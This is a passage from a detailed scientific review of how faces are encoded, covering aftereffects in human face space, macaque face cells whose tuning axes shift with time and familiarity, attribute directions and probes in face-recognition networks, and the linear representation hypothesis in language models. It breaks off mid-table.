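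Oruç and colleagues prefer a simpler account, in which male and female faces occupy neighbouring regions of one face space and adaptation weakens with distance. Adapting to an expanded woman's face then changes how women's faces look more than how men's faces look, because women's faces are closer to it in the space. A transfer of 70% would reflect how far apart the two groups are, and the direction for expansion could again be the same in both.

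### Categories, learning and image differences

Contingent aftereffects seem to depend on the boundary between categories of faces, not just on how much the faces differ. In *Sex-contingent face aftereffects depend on perceptual category rather than structural encoding* (2008), Bestelmeyer, Jones and colleagues compared two pairs of groups that differed by the same physical amount. One pair was male and female faces, and the other was female and exaggeratedly female faces. Opposite aftereffects appeared only for the male and female pair. Oruç and colleagues caution that equal differences between images may not be equal differences in face space.

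To control for that, they chose two men's and two women's faces that were about equally easy to tell apart in every pairing, both for a computer model of an ideal observer and for people. Nine participants saw one of these faces for a tenth of a second, then had to recognise a faint test face. Seeing a different face first raised the contrast they needed, and raised it more when the two faces differed in sex. Sex therefore seems to have an effect beyond similarity. But contingent aftereffects require a weaker effect between the sexes, not a stronger one, so the experiment doesn't explain them. With only two faces of each sex, it is also hard to be sure that sex was the relevant difference.

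The number of known contingent aftereffects raises another doubt. Little, DeBruine and colleagues (2008), in *Category contingent aftereffects for faces of different races, ages and species*, found opposite eye-spacing aftereffects for European and African faces, for adults and infants, and for humans and monkeys. Kloth and colleagues question whether the brain can have a separate set of neurons for each of these groups, each also coding eye spacing, expression and other attributes. People might instead learn during the session that, for example, male faces have wide-set eyes, and this association might produce the aftereffect.

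Kloth and colleagues tested the learning account with gaze. Half of their 36 participants adapted to men looking left and women looking right, and the other half saw the reverse. Everyone then judged the gaze of new faces. The effects of adapting to opposite gazes don't cancel out, because people have at least three channels for gaze direction, including one for direct gaze. Participants became more likely to see slightly averted eyes as looking straight at them, but the increase was the same for male and female faces. Since other aftereffects readily become contingent on the sex of the face, the researchers argue that learning can't be the general explanation.

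This is indirect evidence, and gaze is an unusual attribute because people judge it partly from simple cues, such as the pattern of light and dark in the eye. The researchers also didn't test whether the same photographs would produce sex-contingent aftereffects for another attribute.

Experiments with colour count against another explanation, that contingent aftereffects come from low-level differences between the images, such as skin tone. Tinting two groups of faces different colours creates a large low-level difference but doesn't normally make aftereffects contingent. In a 2011 study that Kloth and colleagues describe, tinting did so only when participants associated the colours with socially meaningful labels, such as introvert and extravert. People probably didn't already have separate neurons for introverts in one colour and extraverts in another, so at least some of this selectivity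 probably develops during the experiment or depends on how people categorise the faces.

Brain scans suggest that the selectivity isn't concentrated in the usual face areas. Ng and colleagues scanned four people while they viewed mostly faces from the adapted combinations of sex and ethnicity, with occasional blocks of the other combinations. The regions that responded more to the other combinations included the cingulate gyrus, on the inner surface of each hemisphere. These regions overlapped surprisingly little with those that respond more to faces than to houses or cars, a comparison in which the cingulate gyrus barely responded.

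### Identity and expression

Researchers can also test independence by adapting people to one attribute and changing another before the test. For example, someone might adapt to an angry face and then judge the expression of the same person or a different one. Fox and Barton (2007) found that expression aftereffects transfer only partly to another person. *It doesn't matter how you feel* (Fox, Oruç and Barton, 2008) tested identity aftereffects across changes in expression. They were just as strong when the adapting and test faces had different expressions as when they matched, for both new and familiar faces.

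Fox and colleagues tested whether this asymmetry arises because two expressions on one person look more alike than two people with the same expression, which would make transfer across expressions easier. They measured how much contrast people and an ideal observer needed to tell the faces apart, and the thresholds were similar for the two kinds of difference. Ellamil, Susskind and Anderson (2008) gave two faces the same underlying expression geometry and varied only the surface features that distinguish individuals. The expression aftereffect still shrank, so differences in the shape of the expression cannot be the only cause.

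In his thesis, *Face perception* (2008), Fox took the partial transfer as a sign of two kinds of expression code, one that depends on identity and one that doesn't. Reaction times show a similar asymmetry. Kloth and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment in which changes of identity slowed people's judgments of expression, but changes of expression didn't slow judgments of identity. Webster and MacLeod suggest that viewers may treat different expressions as variations of one object, but different individuals as different objects.

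The asymmetry doesn't require separate systems, because a single face space can produce it. Consider two people, Ann and Beth, each with a neutral and a happy face:

| | Neutral | Happy | Change from neutral to happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (0, 0) | (0, 5) | (0, 5) |
| Beth | (5, 0) | (8, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Change from Ann to Beth | (5, 0) | (8, −1) | |

The direction for happiness differs between the two people, with a cosine of 0.8, while the direction from Ann to Beth is almost the same for both expressions, with a cosine of 0.99. Under the linear model, an expression aftereffect would be a fifth smaller when tested on the other person, but an identity aftereffect would transfer almost completely between expressions. The difference arises because smiling moves Beth further from Ann along roughly the line that already separates them. The example shows only that such an arrangement is possible,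 since nobody has measured these positions in the participants.

### Why transfer is not an angle

Even a perfectly measured transfer of 70% would not show that two neural directions have a cosine of 0.7. Suppose one group of neurons early in visual processing measures eye spacing in all faces, then passes the result to separate groups of neurons for men and women. At this later stage, changing a man's eye spacing affects entirely different neurons from changing a woman's, so the two directions are orthogonal. But if adaptation weakens only the early neurons, the aftereffect transfers completely from men to women. In the diagonal example, by contrast, the directions are identical but the aftereffect differs between groups.

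The measured aftereffect also depends on what the experimenter asks people to judge. Webster and MacLeod point out that if adaptation moves faces along one axis and the test faces vary along another, the measured aftereffect is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the two axes. At 60 degrees, it is half as large as when the axes are aligned, even if every face has shifted by the same amount. A smaller aftereffect in one group could therefore arise just because the test was less well aligned with the shift in that group.

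To measure the neural angle, a researcher would have to record from the same neurons while changing one attribute in two groups of faces. For each group, they would subtract the responses before the change from those after it, then compute the cosine between the two differences. Researchers can do this for any layer of an artificial network.

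## Face codes that change with time, stimulus and familiarity

Recordings from macaques come close to this measurement because they compare the preferred axes of the same face cells under different conditions. A population's attribute directions depend on its cells' preferred axes, so if the axes differ between two conditions, a direction measured in one may be wrong in the other.

### One axis for all objects?

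Neuroscientists disagree about whether face cells encode faces differently from other objects. On the domain-specific view, the brain first detects that an image contains a face, then analyses it with a code that it uses only for faces. On the domain-general view, a face cell works like any other cell in the inferotemporal cortex. It has one axis in a space of all objects, and it responds more to faces than to other objects because faces lie far along that axis.

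If the domain-general view is right, a cell's responses to ordinary objects should predict how much it prefers faces. *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific* (Vinken, Prince and colleagues, 2023) tested this by recording how cells in and around macaque face patches responded to hundreds of objects. It reported that the pattern of a cell's responses to non-face objects predicted its degree of face selectivity. Colour and simple shape didn't explain this relationship, but the information in deep networks trained on general objects did. Responses to objects also provided information about the cells' tuning that responses to faces did not.

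Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, extended the approach to objects in which people see a face. They fitted a linear model to each recording site in eight macaques, using features from an object-classification network and only images without real or illusory faces. The models' predictions of how much each site would prefer illusory faces to similar objects correlated with the measured preferences at 0.71 in central inferotemporal cortex and 0.76 in anterior inferotemporal cortex. Shown alone, the quarters of the image containing the "eyes" produced at least 75% of the face cells' preference, but only about 15% of the difference in how face-like the images looked to people. The cells therefore seem to respond largely to generic features, such as small dark holes, that faces happen to have.

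Human brain scans suggest the same conclusion. Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, trained networks from scratch to predict activity in the fusiform face area and other regions. The networks mostly stayed selective for a region's preferred category even when the training images contained no examples of it.

All of this is good evidence about why face cells prefer faces to other things, but it doesn't settle whether the same axis determines how a cell responds to different faces. Suppose that objects are centred at 0 on some dimension x, faces are centred at 5, and a cell's response to objects is 10 + 2x. Extending that line predicts a response of 20 to a typical face. If the cell's actual response to faces is 20 − 2(x − 5), the prediction for a typical face is right, but the predicted differences between faces all have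 the wrong sign.

### Separate axes for faces and objects

In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Tsao and her colleagues showed macaques 1,525 photographs of faces and 1,392 of other objects, each for 150 milliseconds, and estimated an axis for each category separately. The main results come from 151 cells in one monkey's middle lateral face patch (ML). They found much the same pattern in a second monkey's ML and in the AM patches of two monkeys.

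The study described the images using AlexNet, an early image-classification network. It used PCA to reduce the activation vectors of a late layer from 4,096 dimensions to 60. Linear regression then gave each cell an object axis, based on its responses to objects, and a face axis, based on its responses to faces.

In the first two dimensions, the object axes consistently pointed towards the region where faces lie, which fits the results of Vinken and colleagues. The face axes pointed in many directions. Cells' weights for faces and for objects barely correlated on the first dimension (0.16) and showed no clear correlation on the second (−0.07). A cell's axis for one category explained none of the variance in its responses to the other. One cell's face and object axes were almost opposite in these two dimensions, although each predicted the cell's responses to its own category well.

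Different axes for faces and objects don't prove that a cell uses different codes. A model fitted to one cluster of images can predict badly for a distant cluster even if the cell has a single axis, because the 60 dimensions leave out some features and errors in the fit grow with distance. To check for this, the researchers repeated the analysis on the 126 most face-selective units in the same AlexNet layer. These units have a single axis by construction, because the 60 dimensions are weighted sums of the layer's units. The omitted features affect them too, yet their face and object axes were correlated, so the method can detect a single axis when there is one.

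We can learn little from this control about how AlexNet represents attributes, because any unit is linear in the features of its own layer, whatever those features mean. The result doesn't show, for example, that the layer has one direction for age or eye spacing. Neurons also differ from AlexNet units in ways that might affect the fit, such as noise and curved responses. The way the axes change within a single response is better evidence against a fitting error.

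### A reversal at 100 milliseconds

The researchers estimated the axes again from 20-millisecond slices of the response. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after an image appeared, the face axis resembled the object axis. After 100 milliseconds, the two became negatively correlated. In the first two dimensions, 62% of ML cells clearly reversed their tuning to faces, and 57% of AM cells did so somewhat later. The object axes stayed the same. A fitting error caused by the distance between faces and objects should not appear suddenly partway through the response to the same images.

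The change was more than a reversal. In a second 60-dimensional space, built from AlexNet's responses to faces alone, the early and late weights were negatively correlated on the first few dimensions and not positively correlated on the others. Cells lost some preferences and gained others. One, for example, became sensitive to a combination of features ranging from close-set eyes and a sharp chin to wide-set eyes and a round chin. The population's responses also became more varied. Explaining 90% of their variance took 79 dimensions at 80–100 milliseconds and 91 at 120–140 milliseconds.

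When trained and tested on the same time window, linear decoders reconstructed faces reasonably well from late responses and less well from early ones. A decoder trained on one window failed completely on the other. Early responses worked better when the researchers used only a few cells, probably because they concentrate on the few dimensions along which faces vary most. With more cells, the more diverse late tuning gave better results.

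Strong firing alone doesn't trigger the switch. The 100 objects that excited the cells most produced 1.29 times the average response of the 100 faces that excited them least, but only the faces changed the axes. Simulated cells whose firing threshold rose after a strong response kept similar axes. The main result was the same whether faces and objects were shown in separate blocks or mixed together.

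### How inhibition could reverse an axis

The switch happens later in AM than in ML, which makes feedback from AM an unlikely cause of the change in ML. The researchers suspect connections between neurons within the patch. To test whether such connections could do it, they trained a network of 100 units that influence each other:

hₜ = tanh(xₜ + W hₜ₋₁)

Here hₜ is the activation vector at step t, x is the input, W holds the connection strengths, and tanh keeps each activation between −1 and 1. The network received the same input for two steps, and training adjusted W until the second output was the reverse of the input. According to the researchers, the model shows that simple lateral inhibition, in which units suppress one another, can reverse an axis. But they trained the network to produce a reversal, so it shows only that this mechanism is possible.

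A simpler example shows how inhibition could reverse some tuning and keep the rest. Suppose two cells first respond as x + y and x − y, where x is a dimension that separates faces from objects and y stands for eye spacing. Their average response is x. If inhibition then subtracts 1.5 times that average from each cell, the responses become −0.5x + y and −0.5x − y, which reverses the tuning to x without changing the tuning to y.

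| | Cell 1's axis (x, y) | Cell 2's axis (x, y) | Cosine between the axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (1, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 |
| Late | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0 |

The cells' shared preference reverses while the preference that distinguishes them persists, so their axes become more diverse. A decoder fitted to the early responses would estimate x from the average of the two cells' responses and y from the difference between them. It would get the sign of x wrong on the late responses but still estimate y correctly.

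The recordings show a larger change than this example does, since tuning to the finer dimensions changed too. The example also doesn't explain why the switch occurs only for faces. A threshold on total activity wouldn't explain that either, because some objects excite the cells more than some faces do.

### Detection, discrimination or something else

Tsao and her colleagues interpret the switch as a move from detecting a face to identifying it. The early axes point towards faces, which is useful for detection. The late responses distinguish individuals better, even when the faces are artificial and designed to differ mainly in fine detail.

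The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) quotes Johannes Fahrenfort, a psychologist at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam who was not involved in the study. He accepts that faces trigger the switch but doubts that it clearly represents a move from detection to discrimination. He suggests it could also be a change in perceptual organisation or in conscious experience. Yuelin Shi, the study's first author, replied that these interpretations might describe the same phenomenon at different levels.

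Fahrenfort's doubt is reasonable. The monkeys only had to look at a small spot, so their behaviour doesn't show when they detected a face or recognised an individual, and better decoding shows only that the information is present. A fast change in the code also doesn't have to mean that experience changed. The Transmitter's *Cortical activity toggles between seen, unseen images* (2026) describes neurons that alternate between a perceived and a suppressed image about every 60 milliseconds while perception stays steady.

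According to Caltech's *Fixed or Flexible?*, the team plans to show subjects ambiguous images, such as partial faces and face-like objects, and ask what they see. Tsao predicts that the code will change whenever someone sees the object as a face. In the existing data, the change was robust for human and monkey faces, variable for dog faces and weaker for illusory faces. Tsao told The Transmitter that early results suggest local circuits, rather than signals from higher areas, cause the change, but that the team has no "clinching evidence".

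Shahab Bakhtiari, a psychologist at the Université de Montréal, thinks the two sides of the original dispute were looking at the same thing at different times. This is probably part of the explanation, because Sharma and colleagues averaged firing over 150 milliseconds, which would blend the early and late codes, and fMRI is far too slow to separate them. But the two sides also asked different questions. A general object axis can predict that a cell prefers faces even if a different axis determines which faces it prefers.

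### Familiar faces

A cell's axis can also depend on whether the monkey knows the face. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* compared responses to 36 familiar monkey faces and 1,000 unfamiliar ones. The monkeys being tested met some of the familiar monkeys every day and had seen the others daily in pictures and videos for at least a month. The researchers recorded from AM and two other face patches, one in the perirhinal cortex, a region important for visual memory, and one at the tip of the temporal lobe.

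An axis estimated from only 36 faces is imprecise, so a difference between familiar and unfamiliar axes could be due to noise. The researchers therefore set aside 36 unfamiliar faces and estimated a reference axis for each cell from the other 964. They compared this reference with an axis estimated from the 36 familiar faces and one from the 36 unfamiliar faces set aside. At first, both matched the reference about equally well. From 105 milliseconds in AM, and later in the perirhinal patch, the familiar axis matched it less well. The effect was much weaker in the patch at the tip of the temporal lobe.

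The familiar faces that most excited a cell often lay near the middle of its usual ramp instead of at the end. Scaling the responses up or down, or applying any other steadily rising function to them, would have kept the faces in the same order, so familiarity didn't simply make the cells fire more or less. Lowering the contrast of the faces, which should weaken responses without reordering them, left the axes unchanged. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar faces also remained when the researchers matched 30 of each on their features.

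Average firing rate was a poor sign of familiarity, because familiar faces produced weaker responses than unfamiliar ones when familiar faces were common in the experiment, but stronger responses when they were rare. The change of axis occurred in both cases.

A linear decoder could tell familiar from unfamiliar faces using AM responses 95 milliseconds after the faces appeared, when the axes for the two groups were still similar. The researchers explain this as a shift that places familiar faces in a parallel region of the population's response space. The direction that distinguished the two groups was nearly orthogonal to the directions that decoded 20 facial features. This is useful for a decoder, but it isn't evidence of a special arrangement, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly orthogonal. For the 134 AM cells in the comparison of axes, the cosine between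 two random directions would have a standard deviation of only about 0.09.

The late change in AM doesn't seem to depend on signals from the perirhinal patch. When the researchers silenced that patch with a drug, many AM cells fired more or less, but their axes for familiar and unfamiliar faces still diverged. The researchers speculate that the change helps the brain store more faces. In a network that recalls whole patterns from partial ones, a purely linear code limits the number of memories to roughly the number of feature dimensions, while small nonlinear distortions let the number of memories grow with the number of neurons. Nobody has yet shown that monkeys use the rotated axes to remember faces.

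### Local and global linearity

These results require a distinction between local and global linearity. For each condition k, such as late responses to familiar faces, the population formula has its own preferred axes Sₖ and constants Cₖ:

R = SₖF + Cₖ

The code is locally linear if the formula fits well within each condition, and globally linear only if the same S and C fit every condition.

If only C changes, the whole set of responses shifts but every attribute direction stays the same. Early responses to familiar and unfamiliar faces are close to this case. A decoder trained on unfamiliar faces decoded the features of familiar ones well without correction, because the shift was nearly orthogonal to the directions it uses. If S changes, the attribute directions change too. They changed between early and late responses to faces, and between late responses to familiar and unfamiliar faces,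 and decoders trained in one condition then did badly in the other. The original axis model still describes responses within one condition, but its axes may not carry over to another.

A single decoder might work in both conditions even if one trained in the first condition fails in the second. Suppose two cells respond to a feature x with (x, x) early and (x, −x) late. A decoder trained on the early responses might average the two cells, which gives x early but 0 late. Reading only the first cell gives x both times, even though the feature's early and late directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are orthogonal. With hundreds of cells and far fewer features, such weights may also exist for real populations, unless every cell reverses its response to the same feature.

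Training one decoder on both time windows would test this. The researchers' combined decoder doesn't, because it treats each cell's responses at different times as coming from different cells, so using it requires knowing how much time has passed since the image appeared. Even if a single set of weights could read a feature in every condition, there would still be no single direction to add when steering that feature.

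A direction that represents a feature in one set of inputs may not represent it in others. The macaque recordings suggest that researchers testing the linear representation hypothesis should check each direction on other kinds of input and at other stages of processing.

The evidence for changing axes comes from brains and may not fully apply to artificial networks. A feedforward network such as AlexNet processes an image once, with fixed weights, so it has no direct equivalent of the switch at 100 milliseconds. Even with fixed weights, though, a network need not be linear across all inputs. Many networks set negative values to zero, so a unit that computes "age minus 30" gives an output that rises with age above 30 but is zero for anyone younger. A network built from such units is exactly linear within any group of inputs that activates the same units, but its attribute directions can change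 from one group to the next.

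## Attribute directions in face-recognition networks

Researchers can measure attribute directions directly in face-recognition networks instead of inferring them from aftereffects. These networks train on photographs labeled only with the person's identity, not with age, sex or pose. Training adjusts the weights until photographs of the same person give activation vectors that point in similar directions and photographs of different people do not. To decide whether two photographs show the same person, the system computes the cosine between their activation vectors and compares it with a threshold.

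### Reading out what training never labelled

To look for attributes such as sex and viewpoint, researchers freeze the network, collect its activation vectors for a set of labelled faces, and fit a linear probe to them. For sex, they often use linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum of units that best separates two groups relative to the spread within each group. For viewpoint, which is measured in degrees, they use linear regression.

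*Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature* (Hill, Parde and colleagues, 2018) provides an early example. It studied a network that had learned to recognise 58,020 people from about 5.7 million photographs and whose top layer produced 512 numbers per image. The 1,400 test images were laser scans of 70 men and 70 women, each rendered from five viewpoints (0 to 60 degrees from frontal) under two kinds of lighting. On heads left out of the fitting, the probes got sex right 98.21% of the time and lighting 95.21% of the time. Their average error on viewpoint was 6.34 degrees, compared with 17 degrees for always guessing 30. A second network with a different design gave similar results, although it was worse on sex (90.98%).

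The network retained information about lighting even though it could recognise people in any lighting. Hill and colleagues also mapped the activation vectors in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. The map split roughly into a male and a female region. Within these regions, each person's images formed a cluster that was divided by lighting, and the images in each lighting condition were arranged in order of viewpoint. Because t-SNE distorts long distances and angles, the map is evidence of nested clusters but not of any particular direction.

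The researchers then varied the identity strength of the heads. They measured recognition as the probability that two images of one person have a higher cosine similarity than two images of different people (chance is 0.5). This probability was 0.735 at an identity strength of 25%, 0.979 at 50%, and almost exactly 1 for the original faces and caricatures. Many of the weakest faces clustered by viewpoint and lighting instead of by person. Caricatures helped mainly by moving each face away from other people's faces. Lewis's exemplar simulation produced a caricature advantage in the same way, so the result is not evidence that the network codes faces relative to an average.

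### Separate in the space, mixed in the units

Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, moved from rendered heads to 22,357 ordinary photographs of 3,531 people. Probes on all 512 units of the top layer classified sex correctly 91.1% of the time and estimated viewpoint to within 7.35 degrees. Single units gave a very different picture:

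| Attribute | Average share of a unit's variance explained | Units with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 69.1% | 100% |
| Sex | 0.45% | 71.5% |
| Viewpoint | 0.20% | 54.7% |

With only about six photographs per person, identity would explain about 16% of the variance even in random responses, but 69.1% is far above that. The 71.5% for sex is probably too high, because the test treated photographs of the same person as independent evidence about sex.

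Identity is spread so widely across the units that 16 chosen at random still gave a recognition score of 0.95, and two gave 0.72. Viewpoint estimates fell to chance with 32 units and were accurate only with nearly half of the 512. *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) found similar robustness in another network. Some of its units responded mainly to one person and others to several, as in the human amygdala and hippocampus, but the network still distinguished people well after the researchers silenced either group.

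Parde and colleagues then ran PCA on the activation vectors. The first 150 or so components carried most of the identity information. The probe direction for sex lay mainly along components 150 to 200, and the one for viewpoint lay mainly along components above 200. Each unit, however, aligned about equally with components of every kind. Every unit therefore mixes the attributes, but rotating the axes to the principal components separates them.

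### Probe weights are not attribute directions

The ordering of identity, sex and viewpoint needs a caution, because a probe's weights can point in a very different direction from the attribute itself. A probe gives most weight to components where the attribute stands out from other variation, even if the attribute barely moves the vector along them. If the components are uncorrelated within each group, the weight on each one is proportional to the attribute's shift divided by the variance from everything else:

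| Component | Shift from female to male | Other variance | Probe weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The attribute direction, (2, 1), has a cosine of 0.89 with the first component, while the probe direction, (0.02, 1), has a cosine of only 0.02. Anyone who looked only at the probe's weights would conclude that sex is encoded in the second component.

Something similar may have happened in the real network. Sex also explained a relatively large share of the variance in components 2 to 10, where the activation vectors vary much more than in components 150 to 200. Most of the difference between female and male faces could therefore lie in those components. Subtracting the average vector for women from the average vector for men would show where it lies, if the two groups of photographs are otherwise alike.

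### Readable attributes can overlap

Attributes can also be read out well when their directions aren't orthogonal. Suppose the directions for age and sex have a cosine of c. A probe for sex that ignores age can use only the part of the sex direction perpendicular to the age direction, which is √(1 − c²) of the full length. The probe keeps 71% of the signal at c = 0.7 and 44% at c = 0.9, which is enough if there is little noise. The 98.21% for sex in Hill's network is therefore compatible with a large overlap between the sex and lighting directions. The cosines from Parde and colleagues also don't show how much attribute directions overlap, because they compare each attribute with the principal components, not with the other attributes.

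In *Challenging the Classical View*, Schwartz, O'Nell and colleagues (2023) measured the overlap between identity and expression more directly. They averaged a layer's responses over expressions to get one vector per person, and over people to get one vector per expression. They then used PCA to find the five main directions of variation in each set. Their measure of overlap was the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between each identity direction and each expression direction, 25 pairs in all.

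In a network trained on identity, the accuracy of an expression probe on unseen viewpoints rose from 17.6% at the first layer to 44.4% at the last one tested (chance is 14.3%). Over the same layers, the overlap between identity and expression fell, though some remained. So a network can keep information about expression, make it easier to read and partly separate it from identity without being trained on expression. But the overlap also fell from layer to layer in a network trained on aerial images of land.

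Part of this fall might come from the size of the layers. For random directions, the sum would average 25 divided by the number of features in the layer, so each layer needs its own baseline. Comparing networks of the same design avoids this problem. In that comparison, the land-trained network had more overlap than those trained on faces, so training on faces seems to reduce overlap.

### How attributes arrange people

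Probes test one weighted sum at a time. Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues instead tested whether an attribute affects the distances between people (*Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, 2025). They used five face-recognition models and photographs of 1,965 celebrities labelled with 40 attributes, such as "male", "bald" and "smiling". For each value of an attribute, they took at most one photograph per person. They then compared distances between faces that share the attribute with distances between faces that differ in it.

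The statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For example, if 60% of same-sex pairs but 45% of mixed pairs are closer than some distance, the gap at that distance is 0.15. A value of 0 means the attribute has no effect on distances, and 1 means the two sets of distances don't overlap.

Most of the 40 attributes had a statistically significant effect, although training used no attribute labels. But all the gaps were well below 1, so no attribute divides the space into separate clusters as identity does. Attributes that rarely vary between photographs of one person, such as sex, tended to have larger effects than changeable ones, such as smiling. The correlation between an attribute's changeability and its effect ranged from −0.57 to −0.66 across the five models. This pattern makes sense for a system that learns only to tell people apart. However, some attributes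 are correlated with each other, so baldness might affect distances partly because most bald people are men.

### One direction or one per person

Nested clusters don't show whether a change in lighting, for example, moves every person's vector in the same direction. A probe that works for everyone doesn't show this either, because one set of weights can give correct readings of an attribute even where its directions differ, as in the example of early and late responses in face cells. Hill and colleagues' probes worked on heads they had not been fitted to, so the directions for different heads must share some component, but we don't know how much of each direction is specific to one head. Their images could be used to measure this by computing a separate lighting direction for each of the 140 heads and taking the cosines between them.

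Leroy and colleagues examined this kind of variation within a single person. They used a face generator that can vary one attribute at a time to produce over 120,000 images of synthetic people. They then changed an attribute slightly in each image and scaled the resulting movement of the activation vector to length 1. Their "invariance energy" is 1 minus the average cosine between the movements for neighbouring images of the same person. It is 0 if the attribute always moves the vector in the same direction and 1 if the movements are orthogonal on average.

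In the three models that Leroy and colleagues tested this way, energy was lowest for head angle and age and highest for low-level properties such as contrast and illumination. They interpret high energy as invariance, on the theory that a network learns to ignore an attribute by folding the space irregularly along it. In support, they found that further training on images that varied in one attribute raised that attribute's energy the most.

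The measure scales every movement to length 1, so it can't distinguish an attribute that moves the vector a long way from one that hardly moves it. This is odd for a measure of invariance. It is more useful as a test of whether an attribute has one direction, and by that test head angle comes closer than lighting, even among images of one person. A single lighting direction estimated over many faces may therefore not describe any individual face very well.

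### From readout to use

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example of a network that contains information it doesn't use. The network receives three numbers, i, j and k, and its three hidden units compute i + j, i + j + k and k. The output copies the second unit. A probe can read k perfectly from the third unit, but changing that unit has no effect on the output. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes could also accurately read a property from trained networks when the task didn't need it.

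Every direction in the final vector of a face-recognition network contributes to the cosine that decides a match, but the contribution can be negligible. Suppose that vectors of length 1 project onto a sex direction with an average of 0.05 for men and −0.05 for women, and a standard deviation of 0.02 within each sex. A probe would identify sex correctly more than 99% of the time, but the direction would add only 0.0025 to the average cosine between two people of the same sex and subtract 0.0025 for people of opposite sexes. In a network tested in *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026), the average cosine was 0.741 higher for two images of the same person than for images of different people. The probe's accuracy depends on the distance between the groups relative to the spread within them, while the direction's effect on the match depends on the absolute size of the projections.

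It would also be a mistake to conclude from poor linear readout that an attribute is absent. In Öztürk and colleagues' network, a linear classifier identified sex with only 65.1% accuracy, but a nonlinear one reached 95.8%. After they removed all the information a linear classifier could use, the figures were 48.0% and 96.0%. The high linear scores of 2018 and 2020 therefore don't hold for every face-recognition network.

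The drop in recognition after an attribute is removed can overstate how much the network relied on that attribute. When Öztürk and colleagues removed sex information until even the best sex classifier was close to chance, the rate of correct matches fell from 97.6% to 82.4% (with the threshold set to allow one false match in 1,000). Some loss was unavoidable, because a vector that identified everyone perfectly would also reveal everyone's sex. The method also reduces the number of dimensions. Keeping only 22 principal components, chosen without any information about sex, gave almost the same match rate (82.3%), although a classifier could still identify sex 58.4% of the time.

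A better control is to remove the same number of directions at random and compare the damage, as *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes.

Experiments that add a direction need a similar control. Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026), in *SCOUT*, extracted 8,192 directions from each of four face-recognition networks. The average absolute cosine between them was 0.045 to 0.058, slightly above the 0.035 expected for random directions in 512 dimensions. Adding a step of length 1 along any of these directions to one image's vector, also of length 1, raised the rate of missed matches by at most half a percentage point. A random direction might do as little harm. A step of that size at right angles to the vector lowers its cosine with another image of the same person to roughly 71% of the original value, whatever the direction represents.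 If that is usually still above the threshold for a match, the small increase in missed matches is not evidence that the directions don't affect recognition.

### How closely the networks match people

Even an accurately measured direction in a network is evidence about human face perception only if the network and people represent faces similarly. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, tested this with six models that shared one network design. Two had learned to identify faces, one from photographs and one from synthetic images. Two had learned to compress and rebuild the same kinds of image. The fifth recovered the settings, such as face shape and lighting, that had produced a synthetic image, and the sixth classified objects in photographs. The study had 864 people rank pairs of faces, six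 pairs at a time, by how different the two faces in each pair looked. Half of the sets contained random pairs, and the other half contained pairs chosen to make the models' predictions differ.

On random pairs of frontal synthetic faces, no model was significantly better than any other. Pairs chosen because the models disagreed about them separated the models, but also widened the gap between the best model and the noise ceiling, the highest score that the variation in people's answers allows. For synthetic faces in varied poses, the model that recovered the settings and the one that rebuilt photographs did best. For photorealistic faces, the model trained to identify people from photographs did best overall. Across all conditions, the identity model tied for first with the settings model and the object classifier, so a network doesn't need to learn identities to resemble human judgments.

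The layers that best predicted people's judgments also changed, from middle layers for frontal synthetic faces to late layers for photorealistic ones. Hill and colleagues analysed only the top layer, using rendered heads, so their nested clusters may come from a layer that poorly matches how people see such images.

If a network reproduced every distance in a person's face space, the angles between its attribute directions would also match the person's, because the distances among four points determine the angle between a line through two of them and a line through the other two. Agreement on the order of six pairs is a much weaker condition, and none of the models fully met it. Guo and colleagues also compared the models' own distances with people's judgments without fitting any weights, so a network could represent the same attributes as people do but give some of them more weight. Stretching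 a space along one axis changes the angles in it, so two attributes could be orthogonal in the network and overlap in the person, or the reverse.

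## When networks learn linear and orthogonal features

Stretching can also change the angles between features in a single network without changing its outputs. Saying that a network keeps two features orthogonal therefore requires a rule for measuring angles. Theorists have proposed such rules and tried to work out when training should produce linear and orthogonal features.

### Three versions of the hypothesis

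Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated three claims that researchers make when they call a feature linear:

- Subspace: changing the feature always moves the vector along the same line, so "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man".
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the feature.
- Intervention: adding a fixed vector changes the feature and leaves other features alone.

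They connected the three using the last step of a language model. The model turns the text so far into a context vector λ and has a fixed vector γ for each word in its vocabulary. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ·γ), so the log odds of "queen" over "king" are λ·(γ_queen − γ_king). If all male–female word pairs differ along one direction, the dot product of that direction with λ shows whether the model is more likely to produce the female word than the male one, so the same direction also works as a probe for contexts.

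A steering vector for sex must instead raise the odds of "queen" over "king" without affecting any concept that can vary independently of sex, such as whether the word is English or French. Park and colleagues call such pairs of concepts causally separable. Sex and language qualify because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist.

Suppose that word vectors have two coordinates:

| | English | French | Change from English to French |
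|---|---|---|---|
| Male | king (−2, 0) | roi (0, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Female | queen (0, 1) | reine (2, 0) | (2, −1) |
| Change from male to female | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | |

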